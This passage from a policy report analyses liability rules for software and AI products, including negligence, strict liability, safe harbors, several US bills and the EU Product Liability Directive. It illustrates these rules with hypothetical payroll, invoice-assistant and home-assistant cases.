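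Strict liability may increase care less than its supporters hope. In the example, a vendor that had to pay for every loss would still not spend $300,000 on a search to avoid an expected loss of $150,000. It would pay the $5 million if the attack came. The victims would be better off, and no court would have to estimate the cost of a search, because the vendor would do that itself with better information. In effect, each customer would buy insurance along with the software. Dempsey does not want strict liability. He points out that makers of cars and lawnmowers have to remove only unreasonable risks.

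### Lists of flaws and deadlines for repair

Dempsey wants vendors to be able to read the most important rules in advance. His floor would list flaws so well understood that a vendor would be almost automatically liable for the harm they cause. The list might have anywhere from a few dozen to a hundred entries. He would include default passwords, path traversal and buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and an attacker uses the excess to insert malicious code. Flaws outside the list would be judged by the product-defect test, with a safe harbor for vendors that followed sound development practices.

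Much of the material for a minimum standard already exists. By early 2024, the research organisation MITRE had cataloged 934 common coding weaknesses, which lie behind hundreds of thousands of individual vulnerabilities. Dempsey roughly estimates that close to half of the entries on MITRE's annual list of the worst weaknesses had appeared every year since 2019 (Pell and Dempsey). He proposes that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, choose entries for the minimum standard after public consultation, and he expects the industry to press for a weaker list.

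The security specialist Jeff Williams thinks the idea is unworkable. In a comment reproduced in Resilient Cyber's *Software*, he argues that instances of every type of vulnerability range from completely obvious to "insanely complex". The payroll flaw supports his point. If the list simply names path traversal, a vendor is automatically liable for instances that are hard to find as well as obvious ones. Dempsey compares his floor to the safety rule that a lawnmower blade must stop within three seconds. An inspector can time a blade before the mower goes on sale, but nobody can confirm so easily that a large program contains no path traversal.

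A drafter could answer much of this objection by attaching a test to each entry. A vendor would be automatically liable only if a widely available tool, named in the rules, would have detected the flaw before release. A court would judge versions of the flaw that the tool would have missed by the ordinary standard of care.

The Solarium Commission's bill instead gives the vendor 90 days to patch a known vulnerability. This deadline is easy to apply, but a vendor that ships the plain version without any checks owes nothing until someone else notices the vulnerability. Just Security warns more generally against focusing too heavily on known vulnerabilities in software already shipped.

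| Standard | Plain version, nobody knew | Hidden version, nobody knew | Hidden version, unpatched 100 days after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Liable | Not liable if searching cost more than it saved | Probably liable |
| Product defect | Liable | Depends on whether the court considers search costs | Liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Floor that lists path traversal | Liable | Liable | Liable |
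| Solarium Commission's rule | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

A law could combine these rules. A minimum standard tied to specific tools would cover obvious flaws, and a repair deadline would cover reported ones. Negligence would then apply only to hidden flaws that nobody had reported, where the cost of searching matters most.

### How AI changes the cost of care

AI is reducing that cost. Suppose a model can search the payroll program as thoroughly as the specialists for $40,000, another invented figure. The search still prevents $150,000 in expected losses, so skipping it is now negligent, although neither the code nor the flaw has changed. Attackers can use similar models, which raises the probability of harm and strengthens the case for searching.

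A vendor may be found negligent even if its competitors don't use such tools yet. Professional custom carries weight in a negligence case, but Musser notes that a jury can override it in exceptional circumstances. In the classic case, from 1932, Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, even though most of the industry had none either.

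Under strict liability, vendors would start using the cheaper search as soon as it paid for itself, without waiting for a court ruling. But if a rule covers only known flaws, a vendor that searches its code becomes responsible for whatever it finds, so it may prefer not to look and hope that nobody else does.

AI also reduces the expert labor needed for formal verification, which means writing a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that a program has a certain property. Formal verification used to take so much work that few vendors could consider it. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write some of these proofs, and because a computer checks each one, the vendor does not have to rely on the model being right.

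A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws that a search might miss, but only within its stated limits. For example, a proof that a small library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size could help a vendor show that it had avoided buffer overflows, but it would not cover longer inputs or path traversal. Reasonable care may therefore soon include proofs for small libraries that handle risky input, long before anyone expects one for an entire payroll program.

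Making flaws easier to find does not by itself speed up repairs, so a backlog builds up if models report flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them. The backlog alone does not prove that the maintainers were careless, because they have to check each report, and a hasty patch can cause new failures.

These extra costs belong in the Hand formula too. Suppose the $40,000 search of the payroll program produces 200 reports, and each costs $1,000 to check, repair and test. The total is $240,000, again more than the $150,000 in expected losses the work would prevent. But if the vendor spends $20,000 ranking the reports and $30,000 repairing the worst 30, the total, including the search, is $90,000. If there is a 90% chance that the dangerous flaw is among those 30, the work prevents $135,000 in expected losses. With these figures, reasonable care means searching, ranking the results and fixing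 the most serious flaws.

The vendor still has to consider the other 170 flaws. Once it knows about a flaw, it has already paid for the search, so it should compare the $1,000 repair with the harm that flaw might cause. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $5 million loss is an expected loss of $500, so the vendor can reasonably leave that flaw alone. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $5,000 and the vendor should fix it. To judge how the vendor ranked the flaws, a court could look at what data each one exposed, whether an attacker could reach it, and whether CISA had listed the same weakness among those that attackers routinely exploit.

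Under a uniform 90-day deadline, a vendor that receives 200 reports on the same day must fix every flaw by the same date, including those that nobody is likely to exploit. A better rule would set a short deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting and allow more time for the rest.

### When a model's errors make it defective

The payroll flaw is a mistake in the code that a programmer can find and correct. When the wholesaler's invoice assistant pays $10,000 on a $1,000 bill, the code may contain no such mistake. The model produces the reading it calculates to be most likely, and a small share of those readings will be wrong. The wholesaler can easily prove the payment was an error, but that does not prove the model was defective. American courts have not settled what error rate would prove a defect.

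An error rate means little without a comparison, and a court should compare expected losses rather than error counts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human clerks make four mistakes per 1,000 invoices and each mistake costs $200 on average, or 80 cents per invoice. The assistant makes only one mistake per 1,000, but it sometimes pays absurd amounts that a clerk would question. Its average mistake costs $3,000, so its expected loss is $3 per invoice.

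Even the higher loss does not make the assistant defective. If the assistant saves $2.50 in labor on each invoice, the wholesaler still comes out 30 cents ahead. The stronger argument for a defect is that the vendor could have sold a safer version. Suppose the assistant had asked a person to approve any payment more than double the supplier's usual bill. If that step cost 30 cents per invoice and prevented 80 percent of the losses, it would save $2.40. A court could reasonably find the assistant defective without that step.

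The product-defect test works better here than for hidden bugs. The two versions of the assistant differ in cost and safety, and a court can compare them without deciding how hard the vendor should have searched for bugs.

The outcome of a case can depend on which alternative the assistant is compared with. A business can sensibly compare it with human clerks when deciding whether to adopt it, but that test becomes too easy for vendors as models improve. Comparing it with the best model on the market is too harsh, because each new release would make every rival product defective. The fairest comparison is with a version the vendor could feasibly have supplied at the time for the use it advertised, tested on the same kinds of input. An assistant with excellent average accuracy may misread one handwritten invoice in twenty, which matters a great deal to a business whose suppliers write by hand.

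In a negligence case, the court would instead look at how the vendor tested the assistant, whether it monitored errors after release, and what it told customers about them. The wholesaler would need the vendor's test records because its own invoices might show only one mistake.

Under strict liability, what the vendor owes depends on what counts as a defect. If each wrong payment is a defect, the vendor must cover its customers' losses from every error. If the defect lies in the model's overall performance, the vendor owes nothing to a customer harmed by a model that performs as well as it should.

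Lists of known flaws need the most rewriting for AI. MITRE's catalog describes weaknesses in code, and a misread invoice may not involve any. A minimum standard for AI could instead list dangerous designs, such as an assistant that can pay any amount without approval. The Solarium Commission's rule does not fit AI either, because vendors always know that their models will make some errors, and no patch will eliminate them all. Retraining a model to correct one kind of error can also introduce others.

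Regulators could settle some of these comparisons before anyone is harmed. Catherine Sharkey, writing in Lawfare, would treat AI somewhat like drugs and medical devices, which go through a strict safety review before sale and can still lead to lawsuits afterward. For a model that reads medical scans, a regulator could set an acceptable error rate during that review. Invoice software gets no such review, so a court would have to choose the comparison after the money was lost.

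## Write a safe harbor for secure development

A vendor that searches its code, ranks the results and fixes the worst flaws can still lose in court, because a jury may decide afterward that it should have done more. A safe harbor reduces that risk for vendors that follow specified practices. Bambauer and Teplinsky expect a well-drafted one to spare vendors an expensive dispute between experts over what counted as reasonable. But it also shifts losses to victims. If the payroll vendor followed the practices and an attacker used the hidden flaw anyway, its customers would bear some or all of the $5 million loss.

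### Two designs

Dempsey would let a vendor whose software failed the product-defect test escape liability by showing that it had followed the required development practices. This defense would not cover flaws on his minimum floor.

*On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) describes Dempsey's scheme as sorting flaws into easy ones that the vendor should have found, hard ones that nobody could reasonably expect it to find, and those in the middle. The safe harbor lets a careful vendor quickly end a case over a hard flaw. According to Resilient Cyber, Dempsey would allow a claim only after someone had exploited a flaw and caused damage. He would also hold users responsible for misusing software. *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards* (Livesay, 2024) reports that Congress would pass the law and regulators would write the details.

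*Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) proposes two automatic rules. A "sword" would make vendors liable for defined worst practices, such as building in an administrator password that nobody can change, and a "shield" would give them immunity for defined best practices. Courts would judge everything else by an ordinary standard of reasonable care.

Their safe harbor would require both good process and specific features. A vendor might have to run a channel for bug reports and document its responses, and also encrypt sensitive data and check the type and length of every input. They think American cybersecurity rules rely too heavily on process, which makes a company's work consistent without ensuring that the result is secure.

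The shield also applies to each issue separately. Suppose the payroll vendor checked file names by a method on the approved list, but left the bank details unencrypted when the list required encryption. It would be immune from liability for the hidden flaw in the file check, but its customers could still recover damages for the missing encryption if they proved that encryption would have made the stolen files useless. Dempsey's safe harbor depends more on the vendor's development process as a whole, which makes it simpler to apply but can let a vendor with a good overall record escape liability for one bad omission.

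The two designs would probably lead to the same result for a notorious flaw. In 2023, criminals used a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program from Progress Software, to steal data about tens of millions of people. Dark Reading's *Software Security* reported that Progress had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses and intended to claim the full $15 million on its cyber insurance. SQL injection is a natural candidate for both Dempsey's floor and the sword. If regulators had listed it, Progress could not have escaped liability by showing that its programmers were well trained.

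### Choose the practices

The usual starting point is the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The Biden administration named it as a source for its planned safe harbor. The framework asks a company to do four things, which DFRLab summarizes:

- Prepare the organisation, for example by writing security policies.
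- Protect the code from tampering, for example by tracking every change and signing releases.
- Produce secure software by modeling risks, reviewing code and checking components from other suppliers.
- Respond to vulnerabilities by investigating reports, fixing flaws and tracing their causes.

Reformers agree more on the idea of a secure development standard than on its contents. In DFRLab's sample of 123 writings, 34 endorse using secure development standards in a liability law, but only one discusses code audits or penetration testing as part of the regime.

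Dempsey considers the existing frameworks too vague for courts to use in deciding a lawsuit. NIST's framework lets each company choose which tools to use, how much to test and which findings to fix. He would prefer something closer to the 918-page National Electric Code, and he favorably cites a 168-page guide that Microsoft published in 2011.

Lipner, who created Microsoft's process, thinks this is a mistake. In *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024), he points out that the guide requires programmers to fix 32 memory errors, all of them warnings from one 2008 programming tool. Microsoft has since replaced the tool, and the list was never much use to a company with different tools or languages. A universal standard would need separate instructions for every combination of tool and language, and somebody would have to keep them all current. Lipner was running SAFECode, an industry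 group, when he wrote this, so he had an interest in avoiding liability, but his technical point is sound.

A drafter could get the needed detail from the vendors. The law would adopt the general framework and require each vendor to turn it into a specific, dated plan before release, naming its tools and the findings it would always fix. A court would then ask whether the plan was adequate and whether the vendor followed it. Experts would still have to judge adequacy, but they would be arguing about an existing plan that the vendor could not improve after a breach.

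### Decide who checks

A safe harbor can leave it to a court to check the vendor's compliance after harm occurs, accept the vendor's own certification, or require an outside inspection. Self-certification costs little and works for thousands of vendors, but a vendor may not look hard enough for problems or may conceal what it finds. In their 2023 article, Bambauer and Teplinsky note that the law can discourage this by penalizing false certifications, as it does when public companies certify their financial controls.

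They think outside testing is the most effective method and probably the most expensive. At first they would let vendors choose among self-certification, private inspection and government inspection, partly because customers could infer something from the choice about the vendor's confidence in its code. If this produced unreliable results, CISA could send its own auditors, much as the Federal Reserve examines banks.

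Lipner doubts that enough good inspectors exist. People learn to judge a development process mainly by building one, and those who can build one often prefer that work to reviewing other people's. An inspector who doesn't know the vendor's code may be unable to tell a working process from one that only generates paperwork for inspectors. In 2004 the federal government tried to create a scheme to evaluate development processes, then abandoned it, partly because it doubted it could find the evaluators. Lipner concludes that certification has worked only for narrow, well-defined features such as encryption.

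Certification can also protect large companies from competition. In their 2024 primer, Bambauer and Teplinsky warn that established firms may lobby for expensive requirements that achieve little, because small rivals cannot afford them. They cite the Defense Department's certification program for contractors as a warning about cost.

Certification is still an option despite these objections, but they are good reasons to give vendors more legal protection for more rigorous checks. A vendor that signs a form might avoid punitive damages, while one whose product passes an independent test could receive stronger protection.

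### Decide how much protection to give

States have already tried several forms of safe harbor, but their laws mostly protect organisations that suffer data breaches, not the vendors that supplied the faulty software. The best-known is Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018. It gives a business sued by a customer over a breach an affirmative defense, which the business must prove, if it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. The required program depends on the business's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. Ohio requires no certificate, so the business shows in court, after the breach, that its program qualified. The defense applies to tort claims but not to claims for breach of contract.

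Connecticut offers less protection. Since 2021, its law has shielded businesses with a qualifying program from punitive damages, but they still pay for the actual harm. Texas passed a similar law in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. The smallest of these need only simple measures such as password rules and staff training, while the largest must follow a full framework.

The SAFETY Act of 2002, a federal law, offers a stronger model. It gives makers of anti-terrorism products and services certified by the Department of Homeland Security a presumption of immunity from claims arising out of a terrorist attack. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth (2018) announced that it had obtained certification for an electric utility's entire cybersecurity program, which it called the first of its kind.

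| Protection | What happens to the payroll customers' $5 million claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | It fails | The shield in Bambauer and Teplinsky's proposal |
| Affirmative defense | It fails if the vendor proves that it followed the practices | Ohio |
| Rebuttable presumption | It fails unless the customers overcome the presumption | SAFETY Act |
| Damages cap | They recover up to the cap | Solarium Commission's bill |
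| No punitive damages | They can recover the full $5 million but no more | Connecticut |

Full immunity gives vendors the most certainty but the least reason to do anything that is not on the list. For example, the AI search of the payroll program would cost $40,000, leaving aside the cost of sorting its reports, and prevent $150,000 in expected losses. But an immune vendor would save nothing by paying for the search unless the list required it.

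A damages cap weakens the incentive less. Suppose a court would treat skipping the search as negligence, but the law caps damages at $1 million. Skipping the search costs the vendor an expected $30,000, or 3 percent of the cap, so the vendor saves money by not searching. With a $2 million cap, the expected cost is $60,000 and the search is worth buying. The vendor's interest matches its customers' only if the cap exceeds about $1.33 million.

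Bambauer and Teplinsky recognize that vendors might do no more than their shield requires. They would make the requirements strict enough that this would not matter, and perhaps subsidize further precautions. This approach depends on regulators knowing in advance which precautions will matter, and AI tools are quickly changing the cost of precautions.

A rebuttable presumption works better under that change. The law would presume that a vendor following the practices took reasonable care, but customers could win by proving that a cheap, widely available measure outside the list would have prevented the harm. Lipner objects that lawyers would respond to every breach by suing and citing the flaw itself as proof of a bad process. Even unsuccessful suits would divert money from security. Judges could dismiss many of them early if the law required customers to name the missing measure when they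 sued and to attach an expert's statement. Many states already require something similar in medical malpractice cases.

### Deny protection to a vendor that ignored a known flaw

Suppose the payroll vendor passes an inspection in January, learns about the hidden flaw in March and does nothing. An attacker exploits the flaw in September. If the safe harbor depends only on how the vendor developed the program, the vendor may keep its protection even though it could have prevented the loss with an afternoon's work.

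Denying protection for any flaw the vendor knew about would discourage vendors from searching for flaws and punish those that sensibly left minor ones alone.

Utah's data-breach law has a better rule, which a drafter could copy for software. A business loses its defense if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered the breach as a result. A risk assessment alone does not count as notice, so a business can look for weaknesses without giving up its defense. A software vendor should also lose its protection if it makes false statements to an inspector or makes major changes to the software that nobody has checked.

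Bambauer and Teplinsky's plan for confidential reporting needs similar care. It would let developers tell CISA about vulnerabilities without fear that the reports will appear in a lawsuit, and it is modeled on the 2015 threat-sharing law that banks and utilities want Congress to renew. Confidentiality would encourage reporting, but it could also hide the best evidence that a vendor knew about a flaw and left it unfixed. The new law could keep the report out of court while letting customers obtain the vendor's internal records and question its engineers.

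### Keep the list current

Good practice changes as attackers find new methods. Lipner notes that web developers routinely wrote code open to cross-site scripting, in which a malicious page tricks a user's browser into sending commands to another site, until researchers identified the problem in 2000. A safe harbor list of practices written in 1999 would have protected vendors whose programs had many such flaws. A list can also preserve bad advice, such as the regular password changes that the FTC once expected and later questioned.

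Ohio gives a business one year to adapt when the framework it follows changes, and Connecticut gives six months. Bambauer and Teplinsky would have CISA update both their lists every year and add newly discovered worst practices in an emergency. CISA should also be able to remove an approved practice just as quickly, because a vendor with immunity has little reason to abandon a method that no longer works.

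Old software needs a transition period. Under the proposal, the shield would protect code of any age as soon as it complied, but the sword would not apply for three years, about half the typical life of a program. Regulators could extend that delay by up to two years in cases of hardship. The proposal also raises the possibility of capping damages for small businesses and volunteer projects, except for software used mainly in critical infrastructure.

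### What NIST asks of a model developer

In July 2024, NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a profile that extends its secure software development framework to generative AI. The profile is for firms that build models, firms that put models into other products, and organisations that acquire those models or products. It recommends that developers record where training data came from, check the data for tampering before using it, restrict access to a model's weights, and store the weights apart from other material. A firm that obtains a model from someone else should scan it for malicious content and test it before use. The profile does not cover the deployment or operation of AI systems.

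These practices are a reasonable basis for protecting a vendor when an attacker compromises its component during development. If the provider of the invoice model had checked its data and guarded its weights, but a skilled attacker still tampered with them, the provider could show that it had followed the profile's recommendations.

The practices are much weaker evidence of whether a component is faulty. A developer can use clean data, protect the weights and document every test, and still produce a model that misreads handwriting or follows instructions hidden in an invoice. The profile includes testing but does not set an acceptable error rate for paying invoices. A reviewer also cannot find such errors by reading the model's weights.

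If the integrator tests the invoice assistant on 3,000 invoices and finds no wrong payments, the test still cannot confidently rule out error rates below one in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of a test with no errors would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent. A wholesaler with 100,000 invoices a year could therefore still see up to 100 wrong payments. The calculation also assumes that the wholesaler's invoices resemble those in the test, but a fraudster will try to write one that differs.

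A safe harbor for AI should therefore require more than a good process. When a component is faulty, the safe harbor could protect an integrator only if the product met a published error rate for its advertised use and had suitable limits, such as human approval for unusually large payments. Bambauer and Teplinsky's shield requires specific features, which could include such limits.

### AI safe harbor bills

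Two bills introduced in 2025 tied protection to other conditions. In June, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. The bill would make AI developers immune from civil claims over errors that occur when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use AI products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior and a description of how it trained and tested the model and where the model performs badly. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

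The theory is that a well-informed professional can catch the errors. An accountant who knows that the invoice assistant misreads one handwritten invoice in twenty can check the handwritten ones. But immunity under the bill depends on disclosure rather than safety, so the developer of an unreliable model with accurate documentation would receive the same immunity as the developer of an excellent one. A client who lost money could sue only the accountant, who cannot retrain the model. The bill would not apply to the wholesaler's own use of the assistant, because no licensed professional is serving a client. Congress does not appear to have acted on the bill.

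An early version of California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had an affirmative defense against claims for injury or property damage. Private certifiers might build expertise faster than a government agency could. But developers could choose their certifier, so an undemanding one might attract the most business. A certificate could also become outdated when the developer changed the model. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2025 and was not revived before the legislative session ended in November 2026.

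### Lipner's alternative to liability

Lipner would use the government's buying power instead of lawsuits. An executive order of May 2021 required vendors selling software to federal agencies to attest that they followed secure development practices. A vendor that lied could lose its contract, be barred from future sales, or face penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The government could audit only vendors whose products showed a suspicious pattern of vulnerabilities, and a few audits would encourage the rest to comply.

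He would also make vendors publish detailed descriptions of their development processes. Customers could compare these descriptions before buying, and independent researchers could check whether the flaws in a vendor's software were consistent with the process it described. This would address one cause of the market's failure, which is that buyers can't see how carefully a vendor works. He thinks the benefits would reach private customers too, because the government mostly buys the same commercial software as everyone else.

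The plan would not compensate customers that lose money, and it depends on the government continuing to ask vendors for attestations. In June 2025, President Trump canceled a Biden-era plan for vendors to send CISA evidence supporting their attestations. In January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the rule that agencies must collect attestations at all, so each agency now decides whether to request them. The False Claims Act still applies to vendors that mislead the government. In July 2025, the biotechnology company Illumina, without admitting liability, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies genetic sequencers with software vulnerabilities.

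Lipner wrote in 2024, before these changes, which weaken his claim that the government already had a better mechanism. A president can undo a procurement rule with a memo, but only Congress can repeal a liability statute. But his proposal for public process descriptions does not depend on procurement, and a drafter could make publication a condition of the safe harbor.

### The 2026 telecommunications bill

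A bill before Congress shows how a voluntary standard might become a legal protection. The *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (Warner and Cruz, 2026) would create a working group in the Commerce Department to write voluntary security practices for telephone and internet carriers. Independent assessors would certify companies that adopted the practices. The group could also write practices for the carriers' suppliers, so some software vendors might qualify for certification.

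The sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, are responding to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that gave hackers access to at least nine American carriers. Senator Ted Cruz argues that voluntary practices can keep pace with attackers better than "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated". Starks (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* that the group would have 18 months to write its practices and would review them every two years or after a major incident. This is slower than the annual updates Bambauer and Teplinsky recommend.

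The Federal Communications Commission had proposed a mandatory alternative, under which carriers would have certified every year that they had a plan for managing security risks, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. The agency withdrew the proposal in late 2025. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), it called the requirements ineffective and said they rested partly on a misreading of the law. Senator Mark Warner, the new bill's Democratic sponsor, was among those who criticized the withdrawal.

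Alan Butler, executive director of EPIC, says the bill would limit liability and state enforcement, which he argues is dangerous while AI systems are uncovering vulnerabilities at an alarming pace. His concern is well founded if protection depends on a weak list of voluntary practices. Companies would then treat that list as the real standard, and customers and states would have less power to demand better.

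The bill's rules on who writes the list therefore matter a great deal. The group would include officials from seven federal bodies and members from carriers, equipment makers, software providers, local government and universities. One co-chair would be a Commerce Department official, and the industry members would elect the other. Members could not vote on matters from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". But if following the practices limits liability, every carrier benefits from an easy list. A strict reading of the rule could bar most of the industry members from voting on the list, which is the group's main task, while a loose reading would let carriers help decide how little they must do to earn protection.

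Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill on 18 November while Democrats boycotted the meeting. Johnson (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* that the boycott left the bill's fate uncertain despite its bipartisan sponsors. Democrats will control the committee in January, when a new Congress begins and any bill that has not passed must start again.

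## Apply the European Union's strict liability rules to software and AI

American reformers mostly want to cover financial loss and protect careful vendors with a safe harbor. The European Union's new rules give vendors no safe harbor, but they cover far fewer kinds of loss.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Governments must write a directive's rules into national law, so a victim will normally sue under a national statute, such as a German or Hungarian one, based on the directive's articles. The directive's numbered recitals guide courts in interpreting those articles but create no rights.

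A hypothetical case shows how a claim would work. In January 2027, a translator who works from her flat in Germany buys an AI home assistant that controls her heating, tidies her computer files and pays household bills. The assistant, which an integrator built on another firm's model, adapts to her habits. The following winter she goes away for a week. The assistant has learned to save energy when the flat is empty, so it turns the heating off during a hard frost, and a pipe bursts. It also deletes two folders from her computer to free up space, and later pays the plumber €3,000 for a €300 bill.

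### Check that the software is a product and when it reached the market

Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. Recital 13 specifically names AI systems and treats software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or over the internet. The translator's assistant is therefore a product even if its model runs on a server abroad. The directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls the service. Recital 17 gives the example of a voice service that operates other devices.

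The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the contents of an e-book. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An AI vendor could argue that a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is also just information, and the courts have not yet settled the question. The better reading is probably that the exclusion covers content that software merely delivers, not advice that a chatbot produces by running.

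The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A product is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or free. The directive's original wording was "after 9 December". Since the old rules cover only products supplied before 9 December, neither set would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

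The start date is harder to apply to software than to physical goods because the directive does not specify whether each new download or subscription is a separate product. Courts will probably have to decide. If the translator's assistant had first gone on sale in 2025, the integrator could argue that the old rules still governed it.

A substantial modification, meaning a change large enough to make whoever made it liable as a manufacturer, can bring an old program under the new rules. For most products, EU or national safety rules determine which changes qualify. Where they set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must also create or increase a hazard. Recital 40 applies the same test to software updates and an AI system's continuous learning, and treats the product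 as newly supplied when the change happens. A vendor that gives an old chatbot control of people's heating might well meet this test.

### Work out which losses count

Only human beings can be injured persons under the directive, although an insurer that has paid one may take over the claim. Article 6 covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Both property and data have exclusions, and some of the translator's losses, for which the figures are invented, are covered while others are not.

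| Loss | Recoverable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Floor and furniture, €8,000 | Yes | Private property |
| Laptop for work and films, €1,200 | Yes | Property is excluded only if its use is exclusively professional |
| Scanner for work, €600 | No | Exclusively professional property |
| Hotel while the flat dries, €900 | Yes | Financial loss that follows from covered damage |
| Family photos, €400 to recover | Yes | Private data |
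| Client translations, €2,500 to redo | No | Professional data |
| Overpaid plumber's bill, €2,700 | No | Purely financial loss |
| The assistant itself, €150 | No | The defective product |

She can recover €10,500 of her €16,450. This includes the hotel bill, because it results from damage to her home, but not the overpayment, which is a purely financial loss. She can claim for a laptop that she uses partly for work, but recital 22 of the directive excludes data with any professional use, to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. If she had a free backup of the photos, she would usually have no financial loss to claim.

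The directive has no minimum claim. The old rules excluded the first €500 of property damage, but the directive removes that deduction (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). This makes small claims possible, whereas the Solarium Commission's bill in the United States would exclude economic losses below $75,000.

If the directive had applied to NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage, its exclusions would have prevented the affected companies from recovering their own losses under it. A patient injured because a hospital's systems crashed might have had a claim. The wholesaler with the overpaid invoice would have no claim, because it is a business and has lost only money. The directive also excludes data leaks, though European data protection law may give the people affected a separate claim.

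Companies are now selling AI agents that handle people's money, which makes the exclusion of financial loss more important. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear the resulting losses. Faridi (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*, reported that Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, discussed outside agents alongside its third-quarter results that day. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, reported that the bank was blocking such agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. By late November, Citi and Bank of America were also warning that customers could be liable for agents' mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could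 be liable* (2026).

Who must pay depends on the account contract and payment law, so a bank's warning does not settle the question. The directive would not help a European customer whose agent sent €3,000 instead of €300. The bank did not make the agent, and the agent's manufacturer does not owe compensation under the directive for lost money alone. Article 15 stops manufacturers from using contract terms to escape liability to victims, but it covers only liability that the directive creates. The customer could still sue the agent's seller for breach of contract, because the directive does not change contract law.

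### Decide whether the software is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective, so the translator's own hopes for the assistant are irrelevant. General quality is also irrelevant, so an assistant is not defective in this sense just because it plays the wrong song. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it and what other products they would connect to it.

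A warning does not make an otherwise unsafe product safe. The integrator's manual might warn that the assistant "may behave unexpectedly", but under recital 31 a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing everything that might go wrong. Instructions still matter because they affect which uses people can reasonably expect to be safe. A vendor that sells an assistant for unattended homes will struggle to argue that the owner should have stayed to watch it.

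The directive's defect test also considers a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable when that behavior causes harm. The integrator therefore cannot defend itself by showing that the assistant was safe on the day of purchase and learned to cut the heating later. The integrator could have let the assistant learn the translator's schedule while preventing it from lowering the temperature below 8°C. Most people would expect a limit like that in a program that controls heating, whatever it has learned.

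The directive does not specify when an occasional error makes a model defective. It sets no error rate and does not require a comparison with human performance. But under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because someone has since released a better one.

Proving that one product is defective may help other claimants. Recital 30 would allow a court to find another product from the same production series defective without proof about that particular item. The recital is mainly about products that people expect to be especially safe, such as life-sustaining medical devices. The same approach would clearly suit identical copies of a program, but two AI assistants that have learned from different owners may no longer be identical.

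### Use security duties as evidence of a defect

Suppose instead that a stranger had used a vulnerability in the assistant to turn off the translator's heating. The assistant could still be defective, because Article 7 requires courts to consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". A court would have to decide whether the vulnerability made the assistant less safe than people are entitled to expect. If it did, the attacker's part in the damage would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to her under Article 13.

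Many of those security requirements will come from the Cyber Resilience Act, in which the European Union (2024) defined a "product with digital elements" as a software or hardware product together with its remote data processing. As adopted, the act applies most duties from 11 December 2027, including a duty to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Duties to report problems took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

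If the integrator learned that attackers were exploiting the vulnerability, it would have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report would be due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

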